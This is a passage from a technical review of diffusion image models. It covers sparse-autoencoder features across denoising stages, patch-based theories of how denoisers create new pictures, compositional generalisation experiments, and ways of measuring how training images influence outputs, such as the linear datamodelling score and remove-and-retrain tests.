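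Another approach is to choose the concepts before training. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) gave each concept on a list, such as blond hair or a boat, its own ten coefficients. They trained a decoder to rebuild Stable Diffusion 3.5's encodings of 1,500 prompts from these coefficients. Swapping brown hair for blond worked in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, though other parts of a picture sometimes changed too. The meaning of each coefficient is clear from the start, but the method can't discover a concept missing from the list.

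### What features show at each stage of generation

Tinaz and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to follow Stable Diffusion 1.4 through 50 denoising steps. They trained separate SAEs on activations from the beginning, middle and end of the process, and used the labels of the SAEs' features to predict where each object named in a prompt would appear. For 5,000 new prompts, they compared these predictions with the objects' outlines in the finished pictures.

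At the first step, when the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture showed nothing recognisable, predictions from the bottleneck had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the real outlines. The overlap had almost stopped rising by the middle of the process. An overlap of 0.26 is modest, since marking the whole picture as the object scored about 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' tests, which used different pictures. The interventions are stronger evidence that the features affect layout.

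For these results, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They added its features to the patches in that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. They tested ten objects, including a dog, a book and a banana, in all four quarters, and used a segmentation model to locate the object in the result. Chance would put it in the intended quarter 25% of the time. In a separate test with 1,000 prompts, they added features for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting to the whole picture. They counted an edit as a success if it moved the picture closer to the target in CLIP's embedding space. The last column gives the average visible change in the second test, measured by LPIPS, a score of how different two pictures look.

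| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to target style | Change in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Early interventions could move objects, but those meant to change the style mostly rearranged the scene. In the middle stage, interventions changed the style but not the layout. For example, an attempt to move a large book to the top left turned a teacup there into a book and left the large book where it was. In the final stage, interventions changed only small details of texture. The success rates for style understate the differences between stages, because even a tiny increase in similarity counts as a success. The average increase was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others.

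This seems to conflict with Sammani and colleagues' finding that a style must enter the prompt early, but the two experiments changed different things. A new word in the prompt acts only through attention, while an added feature changes the activations directly, at a strength the researchers choose. Sammani and colleagues also used a stricter test, requiring a vision-language model to recognise the style in the finished picture. The early and middle SAEs do not share features, and Tinaz and colleagues matched the "cartoon" feature across stages by the similarity of its label, so the early version may have represented something else.

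Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs also left much of the activations unexplained. For activations from the runs with the prompt, the SAEs captured between 37% and 65% of the variance, depending on the block, the stage and k. The rest could include things that matter for the picture. Some features were active only at the corners or edges of the picture, whatever it showed, and may exist only to reduce the reconstruction error. The team kept this error out of its interventions by adding the feature directions to the original activations instead of replacing those activations with the SAE's reconstruction. However, a list of the features is still an incomplete description of what the model represents.

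Early interventions on layout needed a strength of 4,000, ten times that used in the middle stage. The researchers suggest this is because information can bypass the bottleneck through the U-Net's shortcut connections from its shrinking half to its enlarging half, and because guidance adds a run without the prompt, which they did not alter.

### Following one feature through time

Separate SAEs for each step can't show how a single feature develops. One SAE trained on the activations of all the steps together uses its features to describe the same content repeatedly, because most of an activation carries over from the step before.

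Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove the part that carries over. They recorded the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during generation, for 50,000 pictures. For each point after the first, they fitted a linear prediction from the point before and kept only the remainder:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (W · aᵢ₋₁ + c)

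If the amount of stripes at the six points is 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, and the best prediction for each point is the previous value, then subtracting the predictions leaves a first value of 0 and five remainders of 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. The stripes now show up only at the third point, where they enter. One sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the first activation and the five remainders together, and each of its features describes a pattern of change over the whole process.

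For 64% of the features in this SAE, at least three fifths of the change happened at a single transition between points, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the raw activations. Only 3% of the features in the raw-activation SAE peaked at the last two transitions, compared with 21% in this one. An SAE trained on raw activations can therefore understate how much changes in the late steps.

Yeung and colleagues tested the timing by switching the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then inferred when the switch happened from how the five features that changed most varied over time. This was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases, while the raw version did no better than chance, at 25%.

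The new method explains less of the variance in the raw activations (47% against 58%) but more in the remainders (31% against 18%). Separate SAEs for each step are still better at identifying when a change happens if a trained classifier can use all their features (63% against 45%), but they can't track one feature across steps. The study covers one layer under one sampling schedule. Its timing test shows when a feature changes, but not what the feature means or whether it causes the change in the picture.

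### Features in diffusion transformers

FLUX has no bottleneck, and its activations are harder to separate into features. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Schnell, mostly at a layer about halfway through. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead because a few dozen directions contained most of the variation in the activations. After they rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, fewer than 30% were dead.

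Shabalin and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from pictures and then judge whether new pictures matched the description. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features generally scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons did extremely well. Adding a feature often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already related to it. For example, adding an anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The researchers suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits what earlier layers have produced.

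*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) made a much larger comparison, using 150 SAEs trained on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs varied in layer, type and how the activations were prepared. The paper found that low reconstruction error is a poor sign of a useful SAE. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features.

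D-Scope lets a user search for features by typing a phrase, without needing written labels for them. For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches from different pictures where the feature was most active, and averages their SigLIP 2 embeddings. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, places images and text in one space, so the program can find the feature whose average is closest to a phrase such as "red dress". This may return a feature for dresses instead of redness, so a second version subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching. On SANA-Sprint, the subtraction raised the average improvement in the target area from 0.0218 to 0.0306.

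The test covered 100 target properties in ten settings each, for a total of 1,000 cases. The program added a single feature direction within the object's outline. The table compares the best SAE on SANA-Sprint with two reference methods that used more information. One rewrote the prompt, and the other added the full difference between the activations of the original picture and those of a picture generated from the rewritten prompt.

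| Method | Better match in target area | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | 0.033 | 0.166 |
| Full activation difference | 0.039 | 0.147 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.038 | 0.393 |

Steering with a single feature gave 86% of the improvement that the full difference gave, and it changed the rest of the picture far less than a new prompt did. The full difference was better on both measures, but it requires a picture of the desired result. The figures for both steering methods are favourable because Xu and colleagues used whichever strength worked best in each case.

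### Would another SAE find the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in the random seed shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs, the type used in most of the image studies, depended more on the seed than SAEs with the older penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

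The features that fail to reappear may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

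The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space from run to run. In the tiger example, the fur and stripes directions span a plane. A second SAE could reconstruct the same activations equally well from two other directions in that plane, each a mixture of fur and stripes. The choice of directions would then depend on the SAE's training run, although the plane itself would be a property of the model.

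Stability also depends on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, about 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, so researchers may not need to train many SAEs to find the reliable ones. The exact numbers from Llama and GPT-2 may not hold for image models, but the results are a reason to repeat a finding with a second seed before relying on a single feature.

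A more basic doubt is whether the learned directions are any better than random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder kept its random starting values. At predicting a property of the input from five features, these frozen versions were only 3–8% worse. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random start reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained SAE. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Interventions with a specific expected result, such as putting a dog in the top left corner of a picture, are a harder test because a random direction is unlikely to produce that result.

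### Why an active feature does not identify training images

If the stripes feature is active, the model is representing stripes at that patch. The direction comes from the model's whole training, which may have included photographs of tigers, drawings of zebras and pictures of shirts. The feature's coefficient doesn't show which of these mattered, or how much.

The example pictures used to label a feature do not show which training images it came from. In the studies of SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and D-Scope, the models generated these pictures, so they are not training images. Searching the training set for images that activate a stripe feature would find pictures with stripes, but the model might have learned the same direction if any one of them had been missing.

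One method that Shabalin and colleagues tested uses a selection of recorded activations as its dictionary instead of learned directions, so a researcher can trace every entry back to a particular patch of a particular picture. FLUX generated these pictures for the experiment. Tracing an entry therefore identifies the data used to build the dictionary, which is easy to mistake for FLUX's training data. It provides no information about the images that Black Forest Labs used to train the model.

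## How does a model draw combinations that were not in its training set?

A diffusion model can draw new pictures because it learns its training task imperfectly. A denoiser that reached the lowest possible training loss would only reproduce training images. Real denoisers don't reach that minimum. They combine small pieces of many training images, and they can learn properties such as shape and colour separately enough to put them together in new ways.

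### A perfect denoiser would only copy

The squared-error loss makes a denoiser predict the average of the clean images that could lie under the noise, which in training can only be the training images x₁, x₂ and so on. Let z be the noisy image, rescaled so that the picture in it has its full strength, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise. If all training images are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives the probability wᵢ that xᵢ is the image under the noise:

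wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2s²) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − xₖ‖²/2s²)  and  prediction = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ

The best prediction is therefore a weighted average of the training images, and images closer to z get more weight.

Suppose there are only two training images, one with every pixel black (−1) and one with every pixel white (1). The weight of the white image then depends only on S, the sum of all the pixel values in z:

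w(white) = 1/(1 + exp(−2S/s²))

With S = 2 and s = 2, the weight is 0.73. The prediction for every pixel is 0.73 · 1 + 0.27 · (−1) = 0.46, a uniform light grey. If S is still 2 when the noise has fallen to s = 1, the weight is 0.98 and the prediction is almost white. Each step also brightens the whole image, which raises S and increases the weight further, so the process ends at the white training image.

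The same thing happens with millions of training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a small lead for one image grows until that image has all the weight. Any new picture must therefore come from a denoiser that deviates from this ideal.

### Assembling a picture from patches

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts from two limits on convolutional networks. The prediction for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it (locality), and the network applies the same weights at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output (equivariance). They worked out the best possible denoiser under both limits:

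prediction for a pixel = Σₚ wₚ · (centre pixel of patch p)

The sum runs over every patch at every position in every training image. The weights follow the same rule as before, but they now depend on the distance between patch p and the noisy patch around the pixel.

A denoiser with both locality and equivariance can combine patches from different training images and place any patch anywhere in the picture. With locality alone, each patch would have to stay in its original position, and a denoiser that had only equivariance could produce only shifted copies of training images.

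In the black-and-white example with patches of 3 × 3 pixels, S is the sum of the nine pixels in the patch around each point. If S is 2 in one corner and −2 in another, the first corner turns white and the second black. In the finished picture, every pixel has the majority colour of its own 3 × 3 patch. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, but a single white pixel on black does not. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with picture size, even though there are only two training images.

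Kamb and Ganguli compared this formula with two kinds of convolutional network, U-Nets and ResNets, without attention layers. They trained the networks on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. Starting from the same noise, the formula and the network produced very similar pictures, with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Kamb and Ganguli had to use the trained networks to set the formula's patch size for each noise level. The patch size was large at the start and less than about five pixels near the end.

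The formula also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, two areas more than a few pixels apart can each develop into a leg, because the prediction for each area doesn't depend on the other.

Self-attention connects distant parts of a picture, which breaks the assumption of locality. For a U-Net with self-attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77, still far better than the 0.48 of the ideal denoiser that only copies. In most cases, the network's picture resembled the formula's patchwork but contained a more coherent object, often with a smoother background. Attention therefore seems to organise local pieces into objects, though the formula can't predict how.

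### Where does locality come from?

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that locality comes from the training images, so the network's design may not be its only cause. Because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, nearby pixels are usually the most useful for removing noise.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 face photographs and generated pictures from the same noise.

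| Version of the U-Net | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard, shrinks the image three times | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Shrinks it four times | Mostly copies of training images |
| Shrinks it twice | Heavily distorted faces |
| Standard, with fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Standard, with edges that wrap around | Pictures that ignore position |

The data were the same in every case, so data statistics alone can't explain the differences. The standard version and the last two also have equally large neighbourhoods, so neighbourhood size can't explain the differences among these three. Levine and Weiss conclude that a model produces good new pictures only if its design suits the kind of image it has to draw. Copying is much easier with only 1,000 training images than it would be in a commercial model, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how often large models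 copy.

In diffusion transformers, the patches most useful for restoring a given part of a picture can vary from picture to picture. In *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026) limited a trained denoiser to a few selected patches and measured how well it could restore a target patch. At low noise, the patches with the highest attention weights were more useful than the nearest ones, while at high noise the nearest patches were about as good or better. Patches selected by one model's attention also helped another model trained on the same data. Transformers may therefore also build pictures from limited context, but that context can come from scattered parts of the picture.

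Kang and colleagues also point out that a trained transformer has no access to its training images during generation. Kamb and Ganguli's formula uses patches taken directly from those images, whereas a transformer has to rely on what its weights retain from training.

### Learning to combine concepts

Patches can explain new arrangements of texture, but not how a model follows a prompt for a combination it has never encountered. The training loss defines the best prediction only for captions in the training set, so whether the model draws a new combination correctly depends on how it has learned the words' meanings.

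*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 5,000 synthetic pictures of circles and triangles, each red or blue and large or small. A U-Net received three numbers for shape, colour and size instead of a written prompt. Its training set contained large red circles and three variations that each changed one property: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The other four combinations were missing.

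The more a missing combination differed from the training examples, the later the model learned it. By the 4th pass through the data, the model had roughly learned shapes and sizes, but it still drew most things in red, the most common colour. Around the 20th pass, it could draw combinations that differed from a training example in one property, such as a large blue triangle. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differs in two properties.

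Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden success by the need to get every property right at once. Suppose that a model needs n separate abilities and has a probability p of acquiring each one at any training step. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If p = 0.05, the model has a 64% chance of having learned any one ability after 20 steps and a 26% chance of having learned all three. After 60 steps, those chances are 95% and 87%. The chance of having all three starts rising later, then catches up quickly. In the experiment, the average accuracy over the three properties rose much more smoothly, so the jump appears only when a picture must have all three right to count as correct.

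The training set also had to show that properties can vary independently. When the only small shapes in it were triangles, the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. After a second round of training that added the missing combinations, the model either kept making the mistake or forgot things it had already learned.

### Abilities that a plain prompt does not reveal

A model may be able to draw a combination even when it gets the picture wrong. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At first, the models drew something close to one of the three training classes. Which one depended on how strong the contrasts in colour and size were. The greater the difference between red and blue in the pictures, the faster a model learned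 colour.

The researchers then asked for blue more strongly, either by exaggerating the colour values in the input or by adding a "blue" component to the activations inside the model. Both methods produced small blue circles after about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. With the ordinary input, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. The models had apparently learned to vary colour and size separately before they learned to do so in response to the ordinary input.

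A test on photographs of faces gave a similar result. The training set had no women with hats, and after 2 million training steps the model still couldn't draw them when given the normal input. It could when the researchers changed its activations.

Incomplete captions make the problem worse. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the captions for red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle, which was not in the training set. As they removed the word more often, the generated triangle changed from blue to purple and finally to red. The model had learned redness as part of being a triangle. They compare this to a commercial-quality image generator that drew a red strawberry for "yellow strawberry". People seldom mention that a strawberry is red, so captions do little to help a model separate the fruit from its colour.

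*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in a diffusion transformer. Leaving each property out of the label in 10% of training cases was enough to make the model fail at many new combinations, even when the request named every property. This may be one reason OpenAI's detailed captions helped DALL·E 3.

Farid and colleagues also compared diffusion transformers with MaskGIT, a generator that predicts discrete image tokens. The diffusion transformers could draw new combinations that MaskGIT often got wrong. Changing MaskGIT to predict continuous numbers closed much of the gap, while using a different image compressor made little difference. Switching to continuous numbers changed both the model's inputs and its outputs, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

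### From three objects to nine

Counting is a clear test of combination because a training set with at most three objects per scene cannot contain a scene with seven. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Apple's Arwen Bradley (2025) trained U-Nets on computer-drawn scenes of one to three simple objects. The models had the same training pictures and basic design but received the objects' locations in different forms. The table shows the number of requested locations up to which each model drew the scene correctly at least some of the time.

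| Form of the location input | Ordinary U-Net | U-Net with enforced locality |
|---|---|---|
| Grid that marks every object | 7 | not tested |
| Grid that marks one object at random | 2 | 9 |
| List of coordinates for every object | 3 | 9 |

In the successful ordinary model, the prediction for a pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and, at high noise, on nearby location marks. The model could therefore draw each object separately, however many others there were. In the two unsuccessful models, the prediction for a pixel could respond to distant marks or fail to respond to the nearby one. When Bradley changed the network so that each pixel could use only nearby information, both of these models drew as many as nine objects. This is strong evidence that locality can cause new combinations in simple scenes.

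The evidence is less clear for text prompts. Bradley asked SDXL to draw a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. Removing a word from the prompt had almost the same effect in different parts of the picture, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right positions. For a prompt such as "a watercolour of a cat", the model can't separate the concepts by area, because the style affects the whole picture. It would have to separate them into different feature directions instead.

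Bradley found some sign of that in SDXL's activations. Concepts of the same kind, such as two animals, changed the activations in more similar directions (0.41–0.47 on a scale where 1 is identical) than concepts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style (0.27–0.33). The second figure should be close to zero if the different kinds were fully separate, so the separation is only partial. SDXL's training data are undisclosed, which makes it hard to know which combinations are new. A smaller model trained on a known collection gave similar results, and it could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that was not in its training set.

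All these experiments recombine concepts that a model has already learned. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own tests on coloured digits and faces, which don't cover learning a new basic concept.

### Concepts that models draw too rarely or too often

A concept can be in the training data yet rarely appear in a model's pictures. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION and had each model draw a picture from every caption.

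To compare the real and generated pictures, they used a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. They trained it on activations from DINOv2, an image-recognition network, so its features describe what is in a picture and not what happens inside the generator. For each feature, they calculated

δ = 1/(1 + exp(a(real) − a(generated)))

where a is the feature's average activation. If the two averages are equal, δ is 0.5. The researchers called a concept suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9.

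Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood textures and dark shadows under animals. All four models leaned towards suppression. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar blind spots (a correlation of 0.82), but the correlation was lower between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt (0.41) or Kandinsky (0.46). Some blind spots therefore probably come from the data, and others from a model's design or training.

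Rare concepts tended to have larger errors, which fits the small experiments. When Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large blue circles in the training set, their model needed about ten to learn quickly how to change colours. The threshold for shape was higher.

The method can miss concepts that DINOv2 represents poorly, and 10,000 images contain few examples of the rarest concepts. A caption may also leave out part of its image, so the model was not told to draw it. Incomplete captions can't explain every omission, because the models left out the white areas of a document even when the caption mentioned them. Bohacek and colleagues also found pictures that closely matched the originals, apparently because the model had memorised a template.

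### What this means for tracing a picture

If a model assembles a picture from many sources, it may be that no single training image has much influence on the result. Kamb and Ganguli's formula assigns weights to patches of the training images, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses those weights to estimate influence.

If 1,000 training patches are equally close to a pixel of blue sky, each has a weight of 0.001. Suppose their centre pixels average 0.6. Removing a patch whose centre is 0.7 redistributes its weight among the others and changes the prediction from 0.6 to 0.5999. A pixel in an unusual emblem might have only one close match, and removing that patch could change the pixel completely. One part of a picture can therefore depend heavily on a few training patches, while the rest depends slightly on each of many.

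A model can learn a concept such as "blue" from pictures that look nothing like the one it later draws. Okawa and colleagues' model learned blue from the blue circles in its training set and could then draw blue triangles, so a search for similar-looking triangles would miss the source of the colour. The model needed the blue circles as a group, because they were its only examples of blue, but removing any one of the hundreds would probably have made little difference.

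## What does it mean to say that a training image influenced an output?

A training image influenced an output if the model would have produced something different without that image in its training set. Researchers call the estimation of such effects data attribution. It is easy to confuse with other questions about where a generated picture came from, so it helps to separate five of them:

- Which training image looks most like the output? (similarity)
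- Which single image would change the output if it were missing from the training set? (leave-one-out influence)
- Which group of images would change the output if the whole group were missing? (group influence)
- Was a particular image in the training set at all? (membership)
- Which model made the picture? (model attribution)

### One painting, different answers

Suppose a model generates a painting of a harbour at dusk with a striped lighthouse. The table lists four pictures that someone might suggest as its source.

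| Picture | Likeness to the output | In the training set | Effect of removing it | Effect of removing its group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour painting published after training | Very strong | No | None | None |
| One of 500 harbour scenes by one painter | Strong | Yes | Almost none | A different harbour |
| The only photograph of a striped lighthouse | Weak | Yes | A plain lighthouse | A plain lighthouse |
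| Photograph of a kitchen | None | Yes | None | None |

A search for the most similar picture would return the painting published after training, which can't have influenced the model. Removing images one at a time would reveal the influence of the lighthouse photograph but not of the 500 harbour scenes, which matter only as a group. A membership test would give the same answer for the kitchen as for the lighthouse, since both were in the training set. Finding out that Stable Diffusion, not FLUX, made the picture would narrow the search to one training set without identifying any image in it.

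Existing attribution methods also disagree about which training images matter. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2% of training images that several methods selected as most responsible for each generated painting. Only about 14% of the images selected by two methods that estimate influence from the model's gradients were also among those with CLIP embeddings most similar to the painting's. Two random selections of that size would share 2% of their images.

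Membership inference tries to find out from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training set. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (Man, Wei and Chen, 2026) cites a success rate of over 60% on diffusion models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half of the tested images were in the training set.

Man and colleagues define infringement in terms of influence, so a model infringes on a work if leaving that work out of training would make certain outputs much less likely. But their detector merges two of the five questions, because it gives a single score for the likelihood that an image was in the training set or that the model depends on it. The detector also has no access to the training set, so it fine-tunes the model on several pictures of the same subject, such as photographs of the actor Zendaya from the internet.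 A high score for one photograph could therefore reflect what the model learned from other photographs of her.

### Leave-one-out influence

The leave-one-out influence of image i is the difference between two trained models:

influence of i = m(D) − m(D without i)

Here D is the training set, and m is some measurement of the output after training on the set in brackets. The prompt, starting noise and sampler must stay the same, because changing any of them would also change the harbour the model draws. The comparison works because retrained models tend to draw similar pictures from the same noise. When Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40% of the training images and trained a new model from scratch, its pictures still looked strikingly like the original model's.

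Training also involves chance, because it starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. A difference between two models may therefore have nothing to do with the missing image. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) studied this with a small network trained on data about concrete. The results varied so much from run to run that the effect of leaving out one example was visible only in averages over many runs.

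Averaging requires many training runs. To measure the effects of 50 examples on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs: 50 on the full set and 50 more for each example removed. Practical methods therefore estimate influence without retraining, and they may measure a somewhat different quantity. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends stating the intended quantity separately from the approximation.

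### Pixels, loss or probability

The answer also depends on the measurement m. The most direct measurement compares the two pictures, either pixel by pixel or by their CLIP embeddings. If the retrained model moves a boat slightly to the left, the pixels change a lot but the CLIP embedding hardly does.

Another choice is the loss on the original output. Researchers add noise to the harbour painting and measure how well each model removes it. This doesn't require generating a new picture, but a model can denoise the original painting well and still generate a different one from the same starting noise.

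*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the most natural quantity to measure is the probability that the model generates the picture. In a copyright dispute, for example, one might ask whether the model would have been much less likely to produce the harbour painting if it had been trained without a certain painter's works. The answer can differ from the pixel result, because a retrained model might produce the original harbour just as often, but from different starting noise.

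The probability is hard to calculate for a diffusion model, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues mostly used the loss and related quantities instead. When they did calculate it, the probability stayed nearly constant no matter which random half of the images they removed, as long as the training set was large enough.

### The linear datamodelling score

The simplest way to check an attribution method is to look at the images it ranks highest. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a useful sanity check but a subjective one, because images can look alike without influencing each other. The paper proposes the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which tests whether a method can predict the results of retraining.

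The method first gives every training image i a score τᵢ for the output in question. Its prediction for a subset S of the training set is the sum of the scores in that subset:

prediction(S) = Σ τᵢ, over all images i in S

The researchers then draw random subsets, often half the size of the full set, train a model on each and measure the output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and measurements. It is 1 if the predicted and measured rankings of the subsets match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

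Suppose a method gives four training images, A, B, C and D, scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0. We measure how well each retrained model denoises the harbour painting, and higher numbers are better.

| Subset | Prediction | Measurement | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 70 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 6 | 74 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 4 | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 1 | 60 | 4 | 4 |

If d is the difference between the two ranks and n the number of subsets, then

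LDS = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 · 2 / (4 · 15) = 0.8

In practice, researchers average this over many outputs.

Real scores are much lower. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on 5,000 pictures of cars and horses. For generated pictures, pixel similarity had an LDS of 0.05, CLIP-embedding similarity 0.04, and the best gradient-based method they tested 0.26. With 50,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, the three scores fell to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.16, so in both experiments similarity was almost useless for predicting these effects.

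Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how randomness in training lowers the score. If λ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and R is the number of models trained per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

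For an image classifier, they estimated a typical λ of 3.43. At that value, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one model per subset, and 0.77 with five. The formula applies to the ordinary correlation, which is close to the rank correlation here. They didn't test image generators, whose λ may differ.

Computing LDS requires training many models. Zheng and colleagues trained three models on each of 64 subsets, or 192 models for each benchmark. Vary and colleagues show that two models per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. In their tests, the corrected score matched the accuracy of the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

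A method with a good LDS predicts which random subsets are better for a given output. But the LDS only compares ranks, so it doesn't show whether the effects are large. If the four measurements in the example had been 70.0, 70.1, 69.9 and 69.8, the LDS would still be 0.8. It also doesn't confirm the score of each image, because with 64 subsets and 5,000 images, infinitely many lists of scores produce the same 64 predictions.

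The measurement also usually covers the whole picture. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) warns that LDS can understate the importance of images that support just one factor. The lighthouse photograph might affect only a small part of the harbour painting, and so barely affect the loss.

### Removing the top-ranked images

The remove-and-retrain test, also called counterfactual evaluation, is more direct. Researchers remove the images that a method ranks highest for an output, train a new model from scratch, and generate again from the same prompt and noise. The method does better the more this changes the picture compared with removing the same number of random images.

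Zheng and colleagues removed the top 1,000 of 5,000 images. For the cars and horses, the median CLIP similarity between the new pictures and the originals was 0.881 with their method and 0.943 with an older one. For paintings, they used a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 5,000 artworks, and the medians were 0.769 and 0.840. Here they removed images only from the fine-tuning set, so the result doesn't measure the influence of Stable Diffusion's original training data.

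Training a new model for each picture is slow, so Serrà and colleagues tested 20 pictures at a time. They removed the 2% of training images ranked highest for each picture, up to 40% of the set in total, and repeated this six times. The table shows the chance that a picture changed more after targeted removal than after random removal, averaged over four measures of change. A method no better than random selection would score 0.5.

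| How the images were chosen | CIFAR-10 | Paintings | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Serrà and colleagues' unlearning method | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

On the captioned photographs, whether CLIP similarity did better than the best gradient-based method depended on how the change was measured. It did better when CLIP also measured the change (0.764 against 0.680) and worse on a measure of visual structure (0.678 against 0.726). A drawback of testing 20 pictures together is that a picture may change partly because of images removed for the other 19.

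Serrà and colleagues consider remove-and-retrain the only reliable kind of test for diffusion models and reject LDS. The two tests measure different abilities. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' method found images whose removal clearly raised the loss on the output, but it couldn't accurately predict how much the loss would change. Remove-and-retrain tests whether a method can find an important set of images, but it doesn't check how the method ranks images within that set or scores the rest.

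The test requires repeated retraining, so it has been limited to fairly small models. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) calls it the "gold standard" but uses it only for models trained on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, because doing the same with Stable Diffusion would take too much computation.

### Attribution by Customization

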